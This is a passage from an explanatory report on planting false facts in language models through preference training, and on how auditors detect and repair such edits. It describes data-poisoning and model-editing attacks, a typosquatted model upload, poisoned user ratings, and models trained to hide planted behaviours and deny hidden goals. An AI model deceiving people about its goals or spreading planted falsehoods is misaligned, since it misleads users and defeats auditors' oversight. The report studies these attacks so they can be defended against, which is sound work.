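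Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest why measuring movement could work better than marking answers right or wrong. In their smallest model, they compared the log-probabilities per token of the planted and true capitals. The difference had moved from −18.4 to −0.15 for facts that still passed the direct test, and from −16.4 to 0.30 for facts that failed. Training had moved both groups by a similar amount, but a pass mark at zero separates them.

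But these facts came from continued pretraining, and the researchers already knew which ones they had changed, so the results don't show how well a ranking would separate a fact planted with DPO from the other effects of preference training. Ordinary preference pairs shift many answers a little, so the auditor has to compare each shift with those in the rest of the bank. If training has taught the model to prefer falsehoods in general, all the shifts may increase together and none will stand out, so the average shift matters too.

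The biggest limitation is that the auditor must have thought to include the edited fact in the question bank. They don't necessarily have to guess which false answer someone planted. If Canberra's probability falls, the shift measured against Melbourne rises too, unless Melbourne's probability has fallen as much. But a bank with no question about Australia's capital will miss the edit. A large database of facts would cover most capitals, but probably not an invented animal or a small company's latest product. The earlier version of the model must also predate the falsehood.

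### Traces of an edit inside the network

An auditor with access to the weights can check whether the network processes a fact unusually. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four editing methods and kept the successful ones. For each fact, they recorded the network's final internal state and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones.

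The mechanistic methods ROME and MEMIT left fairly obvious traces, because the model became unusually confident about the edited facts. MEND and MALMEN, which use a second network to calculate the changes, had subtler effects on the model's internal states. The classifier used to detect edits needed little training data and worked on a different version of the same underlying model. An auditor can therefore train it on their own edits to a related model, without knowing what someone else has edited.

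Youssef and colleagues left edits made through fine-tuning to future work, so they didn't test DPO. DPO might make a model overconfident, since training on unanimous labels keeps rewarding a larger margin. But KDPO stops once the model produces the new answer, and displacement can leave the planted answer with a low probability. The classifier also detects edits whether or not they are true, so an accurate update about a new prime minister could trigger it too.

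Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method that doesn't require a list of facts but does need the weights of both the current model and an earlier one. They ran the two models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever training had changed. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the related words included "culinary". With the differences added, the model wrote about cake recipes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

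The researchers gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models, while an agent that could only chat, with 50 prompts, did so for 39 per cent. But for the 20 models with planted false facts, naming the topic counted as a success. The first agent identified much more of the detail for only 30 per cent of all 33 models, compared with 1 per cent for the chat agent. Every model had been narrowly fine-tuned, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models.

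The traces also depend on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning text, their agents no longer identified the topic reliably. General chat training left almost no readable trace. In Hillel and colleagues' poisoned dataset, ordinary feedback outnumbered the false examples nine to one, so this method might have found nothing.

None of the 33 models had learned its false facts through DPO, which may leave a weaker trace even when the data are narrow. Minder and colleagues think the trace appears because every training text shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by becoming more likely to write about that subject in any context. In DPO, both answers in a pair usually share the subject. If both are about Australia, making the model more likely to write about Australia raises the probability of both, so it does little to reduce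 a loss that depends on the difference between them.

### Searching for an unknown change

A single clue from inside the network may not be enough to work out what a model has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russian interests. The researchers taught the behaviours through example conversations or synthetic documents, then used SFT or KTO to train the models not to admit them.

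An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every version of the agent could chat with the model, and most had one additional tool. The table gives the average success rates for some versions.

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
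| A helper model writes the beginnings of answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Results from an automated program of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools prompt the model in unusual ways and don't require reading its activations. Having the model write the user's message was especially good at exposing one behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The model invented users who claimed to work there, and the agent followed up this clue. This worked in 14 of 16 runs even when training had covered only the assistant's messages. That is mildly encouraging for auditing models trained with DPO, which also trains only on the answers.

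Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The tools' average success rate was 51.3 per cent for models that learned from documents and then had SFT against confessing, but only 22.2 per cent for models that learned from conversations and then had KTO. KTO penalises confessions directly, whereas SFT only gives the model better answers to imitate. In the second, harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

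The test conditions favoured the agent. It could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if one was right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. It also knew that there was something to find, so the rates don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues studied behaviours, not individual facts, and they used KTO for concealment but didn't use DPO. A planted fact might be harder to find than flattery, because it affects far fewer conversations.

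### Why a believed falsehood can pass a test for lying

If a model states a falsehood while still representing the truth, an auditor could look for that conflict. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their 163,016 training conversations mostly contained lies that a reader could identify from the text, for example because the assistant contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on lies that the text alone doesn't reveal.

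One test used eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the models didn't have. For five of the models, the probes rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest denial 90.4 to 99.7 per cent of the time. For the other three, the figures were 83, 81 and 63 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

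The researchers also asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This simpler test did about as well as the probe, with a median score over the eight models of 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for the probe. An auditor who can see answer probabilities might therefore not need access to the activations.

Another test, closer to the case of planted facts, used models developed in China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. The probes scored at least 98 per cent on every model except the smallest. However, the test included only answers that a judge model rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, so borderline cases would probably lower the score.

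One model was trained to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only to business customers. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. But it flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to users of the free service. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different role with free users, and in that role may "believe" that it has no such goal.

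The same thing could happen with a planted fact. A probe for lying needs a conflict between what the model states and what it represents as true. If training has changed both, the model is mistaken rather than lying, and the probe has no conflict to detect. This kind of test therefore becomes less useful the more completely an edit succeeds. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe likewise missed the most plausible falsehoods that synthetic documents had implanted.

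Pandey found that a general signal for falsehood survives DPO. If that also holds for the edited fact, falsehoods planted with DPO could be easier to catch. This is only a reasonable guess, because Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test facts planted with DPO. False alarms would also be a problem in a broad search. If the Bird Labs rates applied to 10,000 statements that included ten planted falsehoods, the probe would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 200 others.

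### Repairing the model

A developer who finds a planted falsehood and still has the model from before preference training can remove the bad preference pairs and retrain from that version. This is often the best option because preference training is a small part of the total training cost. Retraining doesn't help if the falsehood came from pretraining, or if the developer can't tell which pairs introduced it. Someone who downloaded only the edited model may not have a clean version.

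Further training on other subjects doesn't reliably repair an edited model. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models for 2,048 more steps on text that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the planted capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the truth corrects the direct answer, but it can damage decisions that depend on that answer. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using different countries in each, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the capitals of 11 countries with a false one, then trained the model on the true statements for the same number of steps. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. But a program that used their answers to play Guess the Capital was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from chance. Models that had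 never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4 per cent after the same extra training.

Most of the damage to the models' decisions appeared during the repair. The poisoned models had scored between 81.1 and 93.5 per cent in the game before the correction, so the paper is slightly misleading when it describes this as correction failing to restore the decisions. After the correction, the models said a statement was true about half the time, whether or not it was, so their yes-or-no answers were almost random. The program picked the planted capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the damage was not a return of the falsehood.

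This failure may be unusual. Tian and Rizoiu screened nine combinations of model and subject, and this was the only one where the clean models stayed competent enough for a fair comparison. In a separate experiment, they added false statements but kept many of the true ones. Correction then restored the direct answers, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent.

Even there, the falsehood was still easier to elicit. The corrected models preferred the true capital much less strongly than clean models did. When told to use the planted capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for clean models that had received the same correction. A model can therefore pass the direct question after an incomplete repair, just as it can after an incomplete edit.

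Tian and Rizoiu poisoned and corrected their models through continued pretraining, so DPO may behave differently. The obvious DPO repair is to reverse the pair, making Canberra the chosen answer and Sydney the rejected one. Stopping as soon as the model says Canberra would be too early. If Canberra had a probability of 0.50 and Sydney 0.40, the model would favor the right answer, but the shift from the original model would still be 2.67. If the original model is available, the developer can aim to return the shift to zero, and should check that Canberra's own probability has recovered, because reversed pairs can also move probability to a third answer. The developer should also repeat the practical tasks.

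When retraining isn't possible, the developer can supply the correct information with each relevant question. Tian and Rizoiu gave the models trained on the bushfire posts an explanation of the different legal categories, and none of the models' 12 answers then claimed that police had arrested people for arson. Three still gave the wrong number of people charged. The falsehood stays in the weights, so this approach works only for claims the developer knows about and questions they can recognise.

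## Misuse, legitimate uses and the safeguards around them

The effort worth putting into detection and repair depends on who would plant a falsehood and what other methods they have. Most people who could plant one through preference training could also use a system prompt, supervised fine-tuning or synthetic documents, which often require fewer resources or work better.

### Releasing an altered open model

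Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and upload the result under a new name. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME, a mechanistic editing method, to make GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed the original.

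This was a demonstration. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not reveal the edit. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted the model was malicious.

They also claimed that the model stayed accurate on everything except the edited fact. Their evidence was that its score on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed by 0.1 per cent from the original model's, which is weak evidence of accuracy on other facts. Tian and Rizoiu provide better evidence that general tests miss such edits. On 14,042 exam questions, their model trained on false statements about capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points below one trained on the matching true statements.

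Someone planting a single falsehood can use ROME, which requires only a prompt, a subject and a new answer, while DPO would take more work for the same result. DPO might be worth the extra work for someone planting hundreds of falsehoods, since KDPO damaged less unrelated knowledge than SFT did in most comparisons. Someone who wants the model to defend a claim under questioning would do better with synthetic documents.

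Commercial guidance also treats DPO as a supplement to SFT. Together AI's *Preference tuning* describes DPO as most effective for refining a model that already works, and advises running SFT first if the data are far from what the model saw in pretraining. Data that contradict common knowledge probably fit that description. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends always running SFT on the preferred answers first. Someone who followed this advice to insert a falsehood would teach it through SFT before preference training began, and DPO might add little.

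### Suppliers with a product or a cause

A company that runs its own assistant can favour a product by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which takes minutes and is easy to reverse. Text supplied at the time of use can have a strong effect. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), simulated prompt-injection attacks on commercial models succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials.

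But a system prompt isn't stored in the weights, and users sometimes get a model to reveal it. A supplier who distributes the weights, or fears exposure, therefore has a reason to change the model itself.

Preference training suits this supplier better for slanting answers than for teaching plain falsehoods. A question about the best painkiller for back pain has several defensible answers, and the model probably already gives each of them some probability, so DPO doesn't have to move it far. None of the pairs needs to contain a false statement, so a fact-checker like the one in F-DPO would find no factual difference between the two answers and leave the labels unchanged. The supplier could present the slant as a quality standard by telling annotators to reward confident recommendations of the company's own products.

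A political slant could work in the same way as a product preference, through the choice of which true facts an answer mentions. This has not been established, since the closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, planted product preferences and did so during pretraining.

### States and text on the open web

A government with power over a developer can order changes at any stage of training. If the government only wants to suppress a fact, preference training suits that goal, because likelihood displacement would not spoil the result.

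A government without such power can publish false text and wait for developers to collect it. Alber and colleagues simulated this kind of attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and inserted misinformation into The Pile, a widely used training dataset. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, which increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent.

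The increase is modest, but the dose was a hundredth of the one Zhang and colleagues used to plant false beliefs. A later review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, points out that the corrupted models could still perform well on common benchmarks. The attack didn't use preference pairs, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether beliefs planted at such a low dose persist after DPO.

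False text can come from people who have no link to a state and aren't thinking about language models. The bushfire posts that Tian and Rizoiu used were ordinary Facebook misinformation, and they made up less than 2 per cent of the training text in that experiment. When the prompt requested a public briefing on the fires, seven of nine answers from the models trained on these posts included the claim that police had made arson arrests. No answers from models trained on neutral or corrected text included it.

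Researchers staged all of these attacks. As an example of real harm, Tian and Rizoiu mention Amazon's inquiry in November 2020, after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Alexa had drawn on misleading online sources when it answered, and nobody had edited the model's knowledge. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, attacks during use are often more pressing than data poisoning.

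### Is reused feedback the distinctive risk?

Ordinary users of someone else's assistant can't edit its system prompt or run supervised fine-tuning on it, but they can rate its answers. This supports the view that the risk specific to preference training comes from feedback by people the developer has no reason to trust.

The evidence on what such a user could achieve is weaker, because ratings alone rarely made Hillel and colleagues' model state a planted claim in open answers. A user who wants to mislead other people could instead publish a false web page for assistants to retrieve, which might work the same day.

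The attack also requires someone to train on the ratings. Microsoft says it doesn't use prompts and outputs from its serverless model service to train its own or anyone else's models. This removes one way to carry out the attack, but a business that uses the service can still collect its customers' ratings and train a model on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests using DPO to make "targeted improvements based on user feedback and error analysis" to its Nova models.

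Small businesses may therefore be more exposed than large AI companies. If a shop's chatbot receives 2,000 ratings a month, one persistent customer could plausibly supply 200 of them, the number of poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' standard run. The shop is also less likely to employ anyone to check the ratings.

A slant may be easier to teach through ratings than a false fact. A model asked to recommend a laptop will sometimes name the attacker's brand without the kind of special prompt that probably weakened the attack on facts. An organised group could then rate up the answers that name the brand and rate down the rest. This attack seems more worrying than the one Hillel and colleagues tested on facts, although honest ratings of other brands would work against it.

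### Legitimate reasons to change what a model states

A company might want to update a model that runs on a device without an internet connection, for example with the name of a new prime minister or a revised drug dose. If the device has a connection, retrieving a current document is usually simpler, because the company can replace the document without changing the model. For offline models, the results for SD-DPO support using preference training as a final step, after continued pretraining has added the new facts.

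Developers could also deliberately corrupt a model's hazardous knowledge. One proposal is to train the model on realistic virology textbooks that contain false information, so that someone who uses it to develop a weapon fails or sets off a monitoring system. Ordinary unlearning tries to erase the knowledge but may leave traces that an attacker can recover, whereas training on false information gives the model a competing answer.

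Replacing dangerous knowledge with false facts only works if the truth is hard to recover. A demanding test would be to plant 100 false facts, train the model to distinguish the true from the false versions of 50, and check whether it could then do so for the other 50. DPO looks like a poor choice. If it mainly changes the model's access to knowledge, an attacker with the weights might restore the dangerous answers with a little more training. Training on synthetic documents is a better candidate.

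The third use is research. Auditors need models with known falsehoods to practise on, as in the experiments that tested their tools. Even a shallow edit can be useful for this, since auditors will have to find shallow edits too. Researchers have also planted false beliefs to create honeypots, situations designed to tempt a misaligned model into revealing itself.

### The dispute over training on falsehoods

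Corrupting knowledge and setting honeypots both mean training a model on statements the developer knows are false. Critics object mainly that this damages trust. A developer may one day need a model to believe a promise, for example that the company will honor a deal if the model cooperates. A model that has learned its developers lie in training has less reason to believe them.

Pretraining text contains a lot of lies and propaganda, and critics accept that developers can't avoid this. They consider fine-tuning different because developers select the data and use it to instruct the model. Some also think lying to a model is wrong in itself, whatever the model prefers.

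Critics also doubt that the beliefs will last. They compare the model to Soviet party members, who repeated what they read in *Pravda* on the right occasions without necessarily believing it. More capable models might detect that the documents sound artificial and identify which of their beliefs are false.

Supporters reply that disclosure can remove most of the harm. They give the example of a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will include some false information to hinder anyone planning a biological weapon. Students would probably still trust the professor on other subjects. A developer could likewise tell a model that its training included falsehoods without identifying them. Supporters recommend this for any widely used model, but are less strict about research models, which run in fewer copies. As evidence that the planted beliefs can survive disclosure,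 they point out that models told about the technique still gave the planted answers when asked for the truth.

Critics find disclosure less reassuring, because the model learns from it that even its most trusted source of information is unreliable and might then doubt everything its developers teach it. It is also hard to keep research separate from deployment, because a realistic test has to resemble deployment. A deployed model may therefore suspect that it is being tested and that its developers are lying. Supporters acknowledge this problem but add that researchers already lie to models routinely, for instance by claiming to need the answer to a maths problem for a bank robbery.

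The case for telling a model that some of its training was false is strongest when the falsehoods are confined to one subject and the developer names it. A general warning gives the model no way to tell which parts are false. An experiment could settle part of the dispute by measuring whether telling a model about falsehoods in its virology training makes it less likely to accept what its developers say about other subjects.

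Preference pairs strengthen the critics' case, because marking the truth as the worse answer is closer to instructing the model to lie than training it on a synthetic document is. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues linked misalignment to disbelief that persists after training, so disclosure might also add to misalignment if it helps the model keep disbelieving the falsehoods.

### What fine-tuning services check

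Several companies sell preference training as a service. Google offers it for Gemini, and an example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Amazon and Together AI offer DPO. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists DPO for GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-4.1, but only SFT for open models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. The closure removes one route for misuse, but anyone can still run DPO on an open-weight model.

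After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. The categories listed in OpenAI's guide to DPO include hate, violence, self-harm, illicit acts, propaganda for forbidden ideologies and advice that violates company policy, but none covers factual accuracy. OpenAI also screens training files. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes the rejection message and complains that the data were harmless.

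Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar procedure for GPT-4o and GPT-4. Microsoft scans the training data before fine-tuning starts, then tests the finished model in simulated conversations. Both checks look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and customers can't change the thresholds.

These checks could stop someone training a model to encourage self-harm. But they would almost certainly let through a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and would probably let through one that favours a particular painkiller.

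In its guide, OpenAI asks customers to provide a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, but it describes no check that they have labelled the two correctly. In the guide's own sample pair, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a high of 68°F and a low of 57°F, and the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The sample contains no weather data and gives the model no tool for looking it up. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer detail even when it has no support for it, and so invent temperatures.

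A service could also check training data for false statements, but some customers, such as novelists and researchers who study misinformation, have good reasons to train on them. The service would therefore have to know what the model is for, a difficulty that doesn't arise with violent content.

### Signatures and provenance

Users who download a model first need to know where the file came from. A publisher can attach a cryptographic signature, which lets users confirm that they have the exact file the publisher released. Someone who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the PoisonGPT copy. But a signature can't reveal a falsehood that the publisher planted before signing, or one that entered through poisoned feedback. It also doesn't help users who trust the wrong publisher, since the misspelled "EleuterAI" could have signed its own model.

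Hugging Face already restricts who can upload under an organisation's name, and Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that their impersonation relied on users overlooking the missing letter. They consider the lack of any link between a model and its training data a more serious problem. Publishing the data and code doesn't solve it, because random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the weights, and retraining a large model is often too expensive.

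They proposed a certificate that uses secure hardware to prove which data and code produced a model. Their company was developing such a product, so they had a commercial interest in the argument. The certificate would expose an edit made after the certified training, including one by a fine-tuning service that secretly relabelled a customer's pairs. It would not show whether the certified pairs are true, and a company that keeps its data private may not let an auditor check.

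### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, cybersecurity measures against poisoning, meaning attacks that manipulate their training data or pretrained components. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The law firm CMS attributes the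 delay partly to late technical standards and guidance, which companies need in order to know what compliance involves.

Once it applies, Article 15 should lead the maker of a medical system to check where its training data come from and who could have altered them. It would do much less about a general chat assistant that names the wrong capital for a country, because most such assistants are not high-risk systems. General-purpose models fall under separate rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers cybersecurity for general-purpose models.

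It is also unclear how Article 15 applies to two of the most likely actors. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A supplier who makes its own model favour its own product is not a third party, so any remedy would have to come from the accuracy requirement or from other law. One planted claim would barely change an average accuracy score. A user who gives dishonest ratings is a third party, but the supplier invited the ratings, so whether that user counts as unauthorised may depend on the terms of service.
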